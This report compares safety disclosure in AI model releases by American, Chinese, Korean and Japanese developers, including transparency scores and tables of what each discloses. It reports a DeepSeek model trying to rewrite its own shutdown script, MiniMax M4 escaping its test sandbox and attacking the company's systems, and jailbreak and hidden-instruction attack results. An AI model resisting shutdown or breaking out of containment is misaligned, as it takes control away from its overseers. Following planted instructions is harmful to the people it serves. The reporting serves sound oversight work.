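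xAI did something in between. The table in its Grok 4.20 card has one column for the model working alone and another that appears to be for a multi-agent version. The second column has results for chat requests and dashes for the two agent tests, on which the single model had done worst. The card's readers can at least see the gap.

### Gemini 4 Carbon and Neon

Google's record improved after the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro. It published a model card for Gemini 3 Pro on launch day in November 2025, and then a separate safety report. Google DeepMind says on its *Frontier safety* page that the safety reports contain the full results and the model cards summarize them.

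Google's latest models are a harder case. The company announced Gemini 4 Carbon on October 28, 2026, about two weeks after the Argon safety report, and called it "our strongest model with state-of-the-art cybersecurity and long horizon capabilities" (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Carbon*, 2026). It became widely available on November 10 (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*, 2026). Eight days later, *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presented a cheaper model for coding and analysis that Artificial Analysis scored slightly above Carbon.

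Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists a card for Argon but not for Carbon or Neon. The newest date on the list is November 5, so it may not have been updated since either release, and Google may have published safety results elsewhere. According to a footnote, Gemini 2.0 Pro was only ever an experimental release, which appears to be why it has no card. Google therefore seems to still exempt experimental releases, which was its justification in 2025 for the late Gemini 2.5 Pro card. If so, its own rule did not require a card for Carbon before November 10.

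On its page for the Gemini 4 models, Google DeepMind compares Carbon with Argon and three models from OpenAI and Anthropic on 17 benchmarks, and Carbon comes first on 14 of them. The short safety section further down the page mentions only Argon.

Argon's safety results would be a fair substitute for Carbon's if the two models were almost equally capable. On several benchmarks they are, and Argon is ahead on one mathematics test. But on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test, Carbon scored 54.8% and Argon 42.0%. This is Carbon's largest lead over Argon on the page, and cybersecurity is one of the areas where Google assesses models for severe harm. A reader of the Argon report can't tell whether Carbon has passed a level that Argon had not.

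### Transparency scores across the industry

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators covering how each company built its main model, what the model can do and how people use it. IBM came first with 95 points, followed by Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66. All three sell mainly to businesses, which may ask more questions before they buy. xAI and the image company Midjourney tied for last with 14.

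Anthropic (46), Google (41), Amazon (39), OpenAI (35) and Meta (31) scored in the middle. The researchers suggested that large companies like these want to avoid the embarrassment of a very low score but have little to gain from a very high one, which fits the disclosure models.

Companies were most secretive about training data, training compute and what happened after release. Most published some evaluation of risks, but they gave few details of their methods, and none adequately disclosed how much their test data overlapped with their training data. So readers could often find out that a model had passed a test, but didn't have enough information to repeat the test.

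The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Much of the drop came from a change in which companies were scored, rather than from companies becoming less transparent. Only nine of the 14 companies in the 2024 edition were also in the 2025 edition.

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 | −9 |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | −2 |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | −5 |
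| Google | 47 | 41 | −6 |
| IBM | 64 | 95 | +31 |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | −29 |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | −37 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | −14 |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | +16 |
| Average of the nine | 55.3 | 49.2 | −6.1 |

The average score of these nine developers fell by about six points, roughly a third of the headline drop. The five developers that left the index had averaged 62.6 in 2024, and the four that joined, two of them Chinese, averaged 21.5. Seven of the nine scored lower than before, but IBM's large gain offset much of their decline in the average.

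Even the six points are an imperfect measure, because the researchers changed the indicators, adding new ones on how companies acquire data, how people use the models and how companies monitor them. A company could have published as much as the year before and still lost points. The drops at Meta and Mistral are probably too large for the new indicators to explain fully, but the new indicators could account for all of Amazon's two-point drop.

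The index also predates every model in the checklist table, and it measures much more than safety, such as whether a company describes its data suppliers or its energy use. IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can disclose nearly everything the researchers asked about and stay in business. But IBM makes smaller models and has less to lose if a rival copies its methods, so a lab competing for the top benchmark scores might not be able to do the same.

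### Reporting on chemical and biological tests

Narrower comparisons cover the quality of particular safety results. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin et al., 2025) is a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help with chemical or biological weapons. McCaslin and colleagues developed it with advice from 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies, and included a three-page template for developers to fill in.

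The standard covers how a test relates to a real threat, how its makers built and graded it, and how hard the developer tried to bring out the model's full ability. It also covers how the model performed, how people or other models did on the same test, and how the developer interpreted the result. The developer's effort matters because a low score is reassuring only if the testers gave the model suitable tools and enough time, and used a version that didn't refuse the questions.

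A single percentage is of little use on its own. For example, a score of 40% on a virology test would be alarming if experts average 22%, but much less so if they average 80%. If the model refused half of the questions, 40% could mean that it answered most of the others correctly. OpenAI's threshold for Astra is tied to experts' scores, which gives readers a comparison with experts.

In *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, compared seven companies' reporting. It rated Anthropic's chemical and biological reporting for Claude Opus 4 as highly detailed. Anthropic had described more than ten evaluations over 16 pages, with results for people and other models. The evaluations included a trial of whether the model helped participants plan to acquire a weapon, a test of whether it could get past the screening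 that companies use when they sell synthetic DNA, and tests by outside experts. The institute rated Google's reporting for Gemini 2.5 Pro as moderately detailed. In its index that summer, it concluded that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reported substantial testing for large-scale dangers.

Two of those three companies, OpenAI and Google, also published cards late that year. A report can be detailed but late, and a single grade can hide this.

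The Future of Life Institute's next summer edition, *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), has six domains, with "Information Sharing and Public Messaging" separate from "Risk Assessment". An independent panel reviews the companies. The information-sharing grade covers what a company says in public debate as well as what it publishes about its models, so a company can raise that grade without adding test results to a system card. The risk-assessment grade more closely matches the last four items on the release checklist.

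## What do Chinese release documents disclose?

Chinese developers' technical reports usually describe a model's size, design and training method in detail, which American developers tend to withhold. But the Chinese reports contain few safety results, and almost nothing on whether the model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon.

The table below applies the release checklist to one release from each of five companies. The columns for DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) are based on technical reports for models released between December 2024 and July 2025. All four companies have newer models, which the table doesn't cover. The MiniMax column is based on the launch of M4 on December 3, 2026. The compute figures are estimates from the rule of thumb (six times active parameters times training tokens). A dash means no finding either way.

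| Checklist item | DeepSeek-V3 | Moonshot: Kimi K2 | Alibaba: Qwen3 | Z.ai: GLM-4.5 | MiniMax M4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Parameters (total / active) | 671 billion / 37 billion | 1 trillion / 32 billion | 235 billion / 22 billion | 355 billion / 32 billion | 2.74 trillion / 66 billion |
| 2. Training compute (operations) | $3.3 \times 10^{24}$, plus chip-hours | $3.0 \times 10^{24}$ | $4.8 \times 10^{24}$ | $4.4 \times 10^{24}$ | Share spent on one stage |
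| 3. Training data | Broad description | Broad description | Broad description | Broad description | – |
| 4. Base model | Own model | Own model | Own model | Own model | Own model |
| 5. Capability scores | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 6. Evaluation settings | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | – |
| 7. Dangerous-capability results | No | No, refusal tests only | No | No, a multiple-choice safety test only | Described for cyberattacks |
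| 8. Outside testing | No | No | No | No | Promised before the weights |
| 9. Safeguards | – | – | – | – | Some abilities restricted |
| 10. Safety results by launch | None in the report | No, later that month | None in the report | No, the next month | Partly |

### What open developers give away

The first two rows are nearly full for the Chinese models and nearly empty for the American ones. Open weights explain only the first row, because downloading a model doesn't show how much text the developer trained it on. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai published that number anyway, which makes the compute estimates possible. All four estimates are less than half of the European Union's $10^{25}$ threshold. Nobody outside the companies can make the same estimate for the five American models in the previous table.

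DeepSeek also published enough to let readers check one number against another. It reported that training V3 took 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips, or about $1.0 \times 10^{10}$ chip-seconds. Dividing the estimated compute by that gives

$$\frac{3.3 \times 10^{24}}{1.0 \times 10^{10}} \approx 3.3 \times 10^{14}$$

operations a second for each chip. That is about a third of the H800's rated speed for ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, a normal rate for a large training run, so the parameters, tokens and chip-hours are consistent with one another. DeepSeek priced those hours at \$5.6 million, which became a famous record for cheapness. The report also stated that this figure left out earlier research and experiments, though many headlines did not.

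This openness is partly commercial. In 2022 the United States restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips to China, and a month later OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Open-weight models quickly became central to Chinese labs' efforts to catch up, according to *Beyond DeepSeek* by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues. A company that wants other people to build on its model has to explain how to run it. And when chips are scarce, a lab that gets a lot out of a few of them has good reason to advertise it.

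Much of MiniMax's launch page for M4, subtitled "The Intelligence Frontier Under Compute Constraints", is about saving memory. MiniMax describes how it cut the memory M4 needs for each token of context to a quarter of what its previous design used, and how it moves most of that data to ordinary solid-state drives. It claims that M4 on Huawei's 950DT chip produces three times as much text as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 on Nvidia's GB300, even though the Huawei chip has half the memory and 13% of the computing power. MiniMax credits the design of its model for this result. The comparison changes both the model and the chip, so it isn't evidence that Huawei makes the better chip.

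The four technical reports disclose less about training data than about other topics. They describe the kinds of text used and how it was filtered, but they don't list the datasets, so outsiders can't search for train-test overlap. The same is true of American models.

The safety results that do appear are limited in what they measure. Moonshot used an automated attack tool to test how often Kimi K2 would comply with harmful requests, including some about chemical and biological weapons. Z.ai tested whether GLM-4.5 could recognize safe answers using SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as privacy, illegal activity and mental health. Neither test measures how much the model could help someone determined to misuse it.

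That is an awkward choice for an open-weight model. People who download one can train it to stop refusing, often quite cheaply, but its information about viruses or software flaws stays in the weights. So a refusal score is less reassuring for Kimi K2 than for a closed model, and a dangerous-capability score would be more useful.

### DeepSeek-R1, before and after peer review

DeepSeek described R1, its best-known model, in two papers, published in January and September 2025. The papers differ most on safety. R1 reasons at length before answering, and in the January paper, *DeepSeek-R1*, the company claimed that it performed comparably to OpenAI's o1, then one of the strongest reasoning models. DeepSeek released R1's weights at the same time.

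The January paper is generous about method. DeepSeek started from V3's base model and trained it by trial and error on problems whose answers a program can check. For each problem, the model writes a group of answers, and each answer $i$ gets a reward $r_i$, for instance 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. DeepSeek then compares each reward with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

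Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and the others less likely. If 4 of 16 answers are right, each right answer has an $A_i$ of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, the problem contributes nothing to training. An early version trained this way, without any worked examples of reasoning, rose from 15.6% to 71.0% on a difficult American mathematics exam. DeepSeek also described two approaches that had failed, which saved other researchers some work. Within days, Hugging Face started a public project to rebuild what DeepSeek had withheld, such as the training data and code.

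When it released R1, DeepSeek disclosed very little about safety and published no results from safety tests. It mentioned a training stage meant to make the model more helpful and less harmful. It said this stage lowered R1's score on a Chinese test of factual knowledge because the model then refused some of the questions.

*Nature* published a revised version of the R1 paper on September 17, after eight experts had reviewed it. DeepSeek added the cost of turning V3 into R1 (\$294,000), more detail about the training data, and a safety report in the supplementary material. The report covers public and in-house safety benchmarks, tests in many languages, and "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. DeepSeek concluded that R1 was moderately safe without external filters, about as safe as a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and safer with the filters on DeepSeek's own service.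 It also acknowledged that someone who jailbreaks R1 might get a plan for making explosives, that R1's stronger reasoning could make such a plan more workable, and that anyone with the weights could undo its safety training.

According to *Nature*'s news report, DeepSeek added the details about data and safety in response to the reviewers' comments. That explains the timing better than a change of mind at the company would. It doesn't show whether DeepSeek had run the tests by January and left them out, or ran them because the reviewers asked. Either way, people had been downloading and modifying R1 for eight months before they could read the results. The added material is mostly about harmful or biased text and includes nothing like OpenAI's virology test for GPT-6 Astra, with a score and a threshold.

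### SemiAnalysis's count of 857 releases

R1 is one case, but there is a much larger count. SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 15, 2026. The nine are Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which summarizes a Reuters story on the study, gives these results:

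| Finding | Releases | Share of 857 |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety result that could be matched to the model | 31 | 3.6% |
| Of these, result available at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| No safety disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |

Thirteen releases fall outside the first and last rows. They presumably had some safety material but no result for a specific model. The companies published 22 of the 31 results after launch, including Moonshot's for Kimi K2 and Z.ai's for GLM-4.5.

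The 3.6% reflects only what the companies published, and China Economic Review notes that they could have run tests privately. The figure also gives every release the same weight. The nine companies made 857 releases, an average of about 95 each, and most of those can't be flagships. If a company with 95 releases published full safety reports for its four flagships and nothing else, it would score 4.2%, barely above the actual figure, even though it had reported fully on the models that matter most.

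DeepSeek and Alibaba published no safety results even in their reports on V3 and Qwen3, which were flagship models. Still, the figure doesn't show how far the record falls short of perfect. A count limited to each company's leading models since 2025 would be far more useful, partly because it would leave out 2021 and 2022, when hardly any developer in any country published tests for dangerous capabilities.

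The total may also mix strong evidence with weak, since a multiple-choice score like GLM-4.5's and a long report on biological weapons are both safety results for a specific model.

The reported figures cover only Chinese companies, so there is no American percentage to compare with the 3.6%. Calculating one would require counting all American releases, including small open-weight models from Google and Meta, minor updates, and models like GPT-4.1, for which OpenAI declined to publish a system card. The American share would almost certainly be higher, because the leading American labs now publish a card for most of their flagship models, but it would still be well below 100%.

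### Where the safety testing goes

Some of the missing results are probably in government files. Companies must submit a safety assessment to the Chinese authorities before offering a chatbot to the public, and the authorities don't publish these assessments.

Chinese officials release little, and they seldom name companies in what they release. In December 2026, the cybersecurity bureau of China's Ministry of Public Security reported on a year of inspections of registered AI services. More than 60% of the companies inspected had problems with how they obtained, labeled or used training data, and over 200 services failed cybersecurity requirements, according to Faisal (2026), in *China's Police Found Training-Data Problems at Over 60% of the AI Firms*. The bureau did not say how many companies it had inspected. It also named none of them, so a customer choosing between two Chinese models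 would learn nothing about either one.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government-affiliated think tank, handles safety scores similarly. In April 2024 it released the first results of its AI Safety Benchmark, which it worked on with an industry alliance, without saying which model received which score. Anonymity probably makes companies more willing to take part, because a bad score can't embarrass them. It also means that a company could have its model tested and the score published, and still appear in SemiAnalysis's count as having disclosed nothing.

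Such tests have also been hard to keep going. ChinAI, a newsletter on Chinese AI, checked on CAICT's benchmark and two others some time after their launch and found the follow-through disappointing. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported in July 2026 that the authorities had since begun building a state-led safety benchmark, prompted by worries such as data leaks and invented facts. Those are real problems for users, but American system cards concentrate on more severe dangers.

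Other Chinese institutions do study those dangers. In February 2025, several of them launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which calls itself China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). That July, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory published a roughly 100-page safety assessment of about 20 Chinese and Western models. Import AI, a newsletter on AI research, found that the assessment's concerns and results were much like those of Western labs. Such an assessment runs the same tests in the same way on Chinese and Western models, which company reports rarely do.

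In late November 2026, Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organization, reported on tests of whether models resist being turned off. A DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's safeguards and in 12% with them (ChinaTechNews, *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI*, 2026). The 12% figure is the relevant one for people using DeepSeek's website, while the 40% figure is relevant to anyone running downloaded weights, which don't come with those safeguards. Neither figure predicts how often the model would do this in real use, because that depends on whether it meets a situation like the one in the test.

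The US government also tests Chinese models, through the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In September 2025, CAISI reported that an updated R1 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. Agents built on R1 were also about 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions hidden in the material they were working on. DeepSeek had called R1's safety moderate in *Nature* that same month. The two findings are compatible because DeepSeek compared R1 with a 2024 version of GPT-4o, while CAISI compared it with models as recent as GPT-5. CAISI isn't neutral. The commerce secretary used its results to declare that American AI dominates. But R1's weights are public, so anyone can rerun the tests.

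These outside tests can partly replace a missing safety report. But testers without early access have to wait for the release, and by then other people have the weights too. Outside testers also can't tell what the developer knew on launch day.

### DeepSeek's rules for releasing weights

On December 3, 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on severe risks. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It requires one approval to offer a model through DeepSeek's website or paid service and another to release its weights, because DeepSeek loses most of its control over a model once people have downloaded the weights. Before DeepSeek releases any weights, it will test the model in all four areas without the filters that protect its online service, according to Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*. The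 gap between 40% and 12% in Concordia's results suggests that testing without filters is the right approach.

DeepSeek sorts models into three tiers in each risk area by comparing them with what other people can already use.

| Tier | The model's ability in that risk area | Condition for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the standard safety evaluation |
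| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading models offered only as a service | Further analysis against "red lines", strict safeguards and committee approval |
| L3 | At or above those leading models | No release unless the analysis finds a safety margin below the red line, plus committee approval |

DeepSeek's committee has at least seven members, drawn from management, security, legal, product and other teams, and it can invite outside experts. ifeng's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026) reports that if the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to a different version or remove the dangerous ability. DeepSeek also distinguishes between a model's ability to deceive people and its tendency to do so, and it plans to test for both.

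The tiers are based on the argument that releasing a model gives an attacker little that is new if a stronger one is already free to download. This is reasonable for a single release, but every time a company releases a more capable open model, the L1 ceiling rises, and models that would have needed committee approval a month earlier no longer do. A lab could avoid the committee by waiting for a competitor to release a stronger model first. No single company would be responsible for the total increase in risk. The red lines are supposed to be fixed limits, but the standard L1 check doesn't include the red-line analysis.

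The tiers would probably also require DeepSeek to do more safety work on its record-setting models than on its ordinary ones. A DeepSeek model that set the record for open-weight models on a hacking benchmark would probably fall in at least L2, because the tier depends on nearly the same comparison as the record.

The public may not see that work. For an L3 model, DeepSeek must record the safety margin internally. Unless it also publishes the record, people who download the weights will know that a committee approved them but not how close the model came to the limit. The day after DeepSeek published the policy, Liu noted that it remains to be seen whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with business. DeepSeek's next technical report will be the first real evidence.

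### MiniMax M4 and its dangerous abilities

MiniMax launched M4 on the same day that DeepSeek published its policy. The announcement opens with the model's size, 2.74 trillion total parameters with 66 billion active, which makes M4 more than one and a half times as large as Wu Dao 2.0. MiniMax then claims that on most tasks M4 "stands at the intelligence frontier of both Chinese and open-source models". It lists "RSI", presumably short for recursive self-improvement (AI improving AI), as one of these strengths, between specialist knowledge and chip design, whereas Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon treats a similar ability, speeding up AI research, as a possible danger.

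M4 uses only about 2.4% of its total parameters for each token. Which side of the European threshold it falls on depends on the number of training tokens. With 66 billion active parameters, training would pass $10^{25}$ operations at

$$\frac{10^{25}}{6 \times (66 \times 10^{9})} \approx 25 \text{ trillion tokens}.$$

MiniMax disclosed that it spent a further 20% of that compute on reinforcement learning, the kind of trial-and-error training that DeepSeek used for R1. If reinforcement learning counts towards the total, the limit falls to about 21 trillion tokens. Z.ai trained GLM-4.5 on 23 trillion tokens and Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion, so M4 could well exceed the limit.

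M4 differs most from the four older models in what MiniMax disclosed about its dangers. During testing and training, M4 broke some modern, peer-reviewed cryptographic schemes that had no publicly known breaks. It found and fixed many serious flaws in widely used open-source software. It also combined several flaws to escape MiniMax's sealed test environment, gain greater control of outside machines and attack MiniMax's own systems. The company strengthened its defenses in response. These findings appear in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times that presents them as proof that Chinese companies are responsible.

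These disclosures also show that M4 is very capable, which MiniMax had reasons to publicize. An internal model had helped find attacks on experimental cryptographic schemes, and MiniMax published papers and code for them ten days before the launch, according to TechNode's *MiniMax publishes AI-discovered cryptographic attacks with papers and code* (2026). When a company describes its models breaking codes and escaping from a test, it is both warning about safety and advertising. MiniMax's shares rose by more than 19% on December 3, according to Liu's *MiniMax发布旗舰模型M4* (2026). But the formal announcement came that evening, after the Hong Kong market had closed, so the rise could only have reflected expectations or other news.

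The disclosure is useful despite the mixed motives behind it, because users now know that M4 is dangerous in the wrong hands. Nobody could have learned that from the reports on DeepSeek-V3 or Qwen3. But the reported findings don't include how often M4 escaped, how many attempts it had, or what result would have stopped the launch. They also cover only cyberattacks and loss of control, and a model this capable may raise questions about biology too.

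As a precaution, MiniMax restricted some of M4's abilities in the public version and will offer them separately to a small number of Chinese research institutions, much as Anthropic does with Mythos. It has also held back the weights. TrustList's *MiniMax M4*, an entry in a software directory, reports that the company will publish them after internal and third-party safety evaluations, which it hopes to finish within weeks. Customers can already pay to use the model, so the third-party evaluations will come after its launch but before the weights are released. That order makes sense if releasing the weights is the greater risk, because MiniMax can still change or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers.

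## What do national model projects in other countries disclose?

Governments in many countries want their own AI models, partly for prestige and partly to avoid depending on American or Chinese suppliers. The developers they back usually publish a model's size, and several publish far more about training than OpenAI or Google does. But none of the release documents below reports a dangerous-capability test like those in American system cards.

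### South Korea's contest

South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT runs a contest to build a national foundation model, a general-purpose model that companies and public bodies can adapt. The ministry launched the project in June 2025, aiming for at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*).

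The ministry started with five teams. It gives them GPUs and data, and eliminates some of them at each stage. In January 2026 it dropped Naver Cloud and NC AI, though both could apply for a vacant place (The Korea Times, *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race*, 2026). That place went to a startup, Motif Technologies, which the ministry eliminated in August. LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage remain. The ministry expects to choose two finalists in February 2027. A month later, it plans to start a separate 4.7-trillion-won program for frontier models. Lee (2026) reports in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* that it is unclear how the two efforts will fit together.

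Kim (2026), in *Ministry of Science and ICT Releases Detailed Scores for Second Round*, gives the August scores in full:

| Part of the evaluation | Maximum | SK Telecom | Upstage | LG | Motif |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 25 | 8.8 | 9.4 | 7.8 | 11.9 |
| State benchmark | 15 | 13.4 | 13.3 | 12.8 | 12.7 |
| Ten outside experts | 35 | 29.3 | 29.1 | 29.5 | 27.1 |
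| 49 heads of AI startups | 15 | 11.6 | 10.8 | 11.3 | 8.4 |
| 185 members of the public | 10 | 7.5 | 7.3 | 7.6 | 5.7 |
| Total | 100 | 70.6 | 69.9 | 69.0 | 65.8 |

Safety counts for very little. It is part of the state benchmark, which according to Kim covers eight areas: mathematics, knowledge, long passages, carrying out tasks, Korean, reliability, safety and "social safety". If all eight counted equally, the two safety areas would be worth 3.75 points out of 100. They probably didn't count equally, because Upstage had the highest raw total and SK Telecom still received more points. Money Today's *Government, after controversy over 'blind evaluation' of Independent AI Foundation Models* (2026) lists only seven areas, one of them safety, which would make safety worth about 2 points. (That version is a machine translation from Korean, and it also gets the name of the agency behind the benchmark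 wrong.)

Safety can't have decided who left in August. Motif finished 3.2 points behind LG but lost only 2.3 points on the whole state benchmark, so a perfect score there would not have kept it in. The four teams were also within 0.7 points of each other on this benchmark, so a team with a spare month had more to gain elsewhere.

Digital Today reports that South Korea's AI Safety Institute, a state body, helped test safety and reliability in the first stage. So the models got some outside testing, but the published scores combine safety with mathematics and other subjects, and readers can't tell from them how often a model helped with something harmful.

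The ministry was reluctant to publish even the combined scores. On August 18 it gave only the highest and average score for each category, because it feared stigmatizing the weaker companies. Two days later, after criticism, it named the winner of each category. It released the full table on August 27, after Motif objected and the other teams agreed. In Lee (2026), *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*, Motif asks how the model with the best benchmark score could finish last, and whether users knew whose model they were testing. It also complains that the formula shrank its 16-point lead over LG to about four, but any conversion from a 100-point scale to a 25-point one would do that.

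### The dispute over "from scratch"

The contest requires each team, at minimum, to design its model and train it from newly initialized weights. Teams may use open-source designs and code, but they can't simply retrain a foreign model.

Around New Year 2026, the head of another Korean startup compared the weights of Upstage's first Solar Open model with those of a Chinese model and accused Upstage of copying. Upstage answered by showing its training records in public, and the accuser apologized. Similar questions followed about SK Telecom and Naver. Outsiders could raise these questions because the companies had released their models' weights.

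The ministry settled the matter on January 15. Naver Cloud's scores were high enough to pass, but its model used encoders whose weights Naver had taken unchanged from an existing open model. Encoders convert video and sound into a form a language model can process. In the briefing, translated in Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project* (2026), Second Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung said reusing the weights this way broke the basic requirement. Upstage and SK Telecom passed, although evaluators criticized how the two had credited earlier work. The evaluators treated this as an ethical shortcoming, not a technical failure.

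Ryu's evidence against Naver came from Naver's own technical report, which gave the source of the encoder weights. Disclosing the base model, the fourth item on the release checklist, therefore helped get Naver eliminated. This gives the next contestant a reason to be vague, although anyone who publishes weights runs a fair risk of being found out. Ryu promised more specific standards, with scores that depend on how much of the training a team does itself.

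Upstage's newer model is a borderline case under the rule. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) says that Upstage copied 2.3% of the model's weights from its own previous model and initialized the rest at random. In a trial on a slightly smaller model, this cut the training needed to reach a certain level from 21.5 billion tokens to 12.6 billion. That reduction is tiny compared with the roughly 12 trillion tokens in the full run, though the gap was still growing when the comparison ended. Upstage used no foreign weights, and it passed the second stage.

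### What the three surviving teams published

SK Telecom (2025) launched A.X K1 as "Korea's First 500B-Scale Hyperscale AI Model", with 519 billion parameters. The record needs the words "500B-scale", because Naver had called its 204-billion-parameter HyperCLOVA hyperscale in 2021. The successor, A.X K2, has 688 billion parameters, a third more. But both models use 33 billion for each token, and SK Telecom trained the new one on about 8.5 trillion tokens, compared with about 10 trillion for the old one. The rule of thumb for compute gives

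$$\text{A.X K1: } 6 \times (33 \times 10^{9}) \times (10 \times 10^{12}) \approx 2.0 \times 10^{24}$$

$$\text{A.X K2: } 6 \times (33 \times 10^{9}) \times (8.5 \times 10^{12}) \approx 1.7 \times 10^{24}$$

operations. The "larger" model took about 15% less compute to train, and it scores much better.

The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) is unusually complete. SK Telecom gives the hardware (512 Nvidia B200 chips for about 70 days) and the share of each kind of text at each stage of training. It also names its main public datasets, including Nvidia's Nemotron-CC for English web pages. None of the five American companies in the earlier table named theirs. SK Telecom explains how many answers it averaged for the benchmarks and how it ran its rivals' models. On one test of long documents, it removed 87 of the 503 questions because they contained Chinese characters. This moved A.X K2 from third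 place to second, and SK Telecom published both rankings.

SK Telecom also published a safety test. Its staff wrote 224 Korean prompts designed to get harmful answers, and most of these prompts were conversations that built up over several messages. OpenAI's GPT-5 judged whether each one had succeeded.

| Model | Successful attacks, reasoning off | Successful attacks, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
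| A.X K2 | 12.1% | 33.9% |
| A.X K1 | 59.4% | 65.2% |
| Qwen3.5 (Alibaba) | 21.9% | 21.0% |
| GLM-5.1 (Z.ai) | 66.1% | 40.6% |

SK Telecom deserves credit for publishing the second column, where its model loses to Alibaba's. The company measured nearly all its headline capability scores with reasoning on, so the version that does best on benchmarks is also almost three times as easy to attack. For prompts about malicious use, the attacks succeeded 52.6% of the time. The table also shows, eight months after A.X K1's launch, how weak that model had been. Like Moonshot's test of Kimi K2, though, it covers refusals and not dangerous capabilities.

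Upstage discloses the size of Solar Open 2 (250 billion parameters, 15 billion active), the number of training tokens and the proportions of real and synthetic text, but it treats the data for two later training stages as outside the report's scope. Its main claim is that the model has the highest average score on Korean benchmarks among those it compared. The body of the report contains no safety scores. The closest result is from a blind comparison with a DeepSeek model over 835 turns of Korean conversation, where Upstage reports its widest leads on alignment, honesty and safety. The judges chose the answers they preferred under Korean norms, so the comparison doesn't measure how often the model complied with dangerous requests.

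LG's first entry, K-EXAONE, has 236 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active. LG published the number of training tokens and results from jailbreak and Korean safety tests. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) notes that LG did not publish the model's knowledge cutoff, the date when its training data ends. Without that date, outsiders can't easily tell whether the model could have seen a benchmark's questions during training.

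LG then built a much larger model, K-EXAONE 2.0. Lim Woo-hyung, LG's co-head of AI research, defended this as a necessary strategic choice because small models alone would not close the gap with the global companies (안 and 서, 2026, *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것"*, in Korean). Although the model scored 31 on the Artificial Analysis index, the lowest of the four teams (The Asia Business Daily, *Motif Scores High on AAII Benchmark but Eliminated in Second Evaluation*), the experts and the public still ranked LG first.

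### Rakuten AI 3.0

The Japanese online retailer Rakuten announced Rakuten AI 3.0 in December 2025 as "Japan's largest high-performance AI model". It had developed the model under GENIAC, a government program that subsidizes computing for AI developers, and reported a size of about 700 billion parameters. When it released the weights in March 2026, Rakuten credited the open-source community in general terms but didn't name a base model.

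The configuration file in Rakuten's download specified the architecture of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. After users pointed this out, Rakuten added a notice with DeepSeek's license.

A matching architecture doesn't prove that a company reused the weights. A.X K2 has the same number of layers (61), width and number of experts as DeepSeek-V3, but SK Telecom trained it from scratch and documented the training. Rakuten published no comparable account of training a model of this size from scratch. The license notice and the general credit to open source make DeepSeek-V3 by far the most likely starting point for Rakuten's model.

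If so, the record was accurate in a narrow sense, but its number came from the base model, and Rakuten's model would have failed South Korea's test. Naming the base would have taken one sentence, so a small staff or a tight deadline can't explain the omission. Users could also have used the name to find the weaknesses that American government testers had found in DeepSeek-R1, which is built on the same base.

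### India, the United Arab Emirates, Russia and France

The Indian government chose the startup Sarvam in April 2025 to build the country's first "sovereign" large language model. The next month Sarvam released a model that it openly said was based on one from Mistral, and critics in India complained that the model was not really Indian. Sarvam stressed that it had trained its 2026 flagship from scratch in India. The flagship has 105 billion parameters, about 10 billion of them active, and Sarvam disclosed that it was trained on 12 trillion tokens, which implies about $7 \times 10^{23}$ training operations. Sarvam described its safety training, including examples of risks specific to India, but its launch post concentrated on capability scores.

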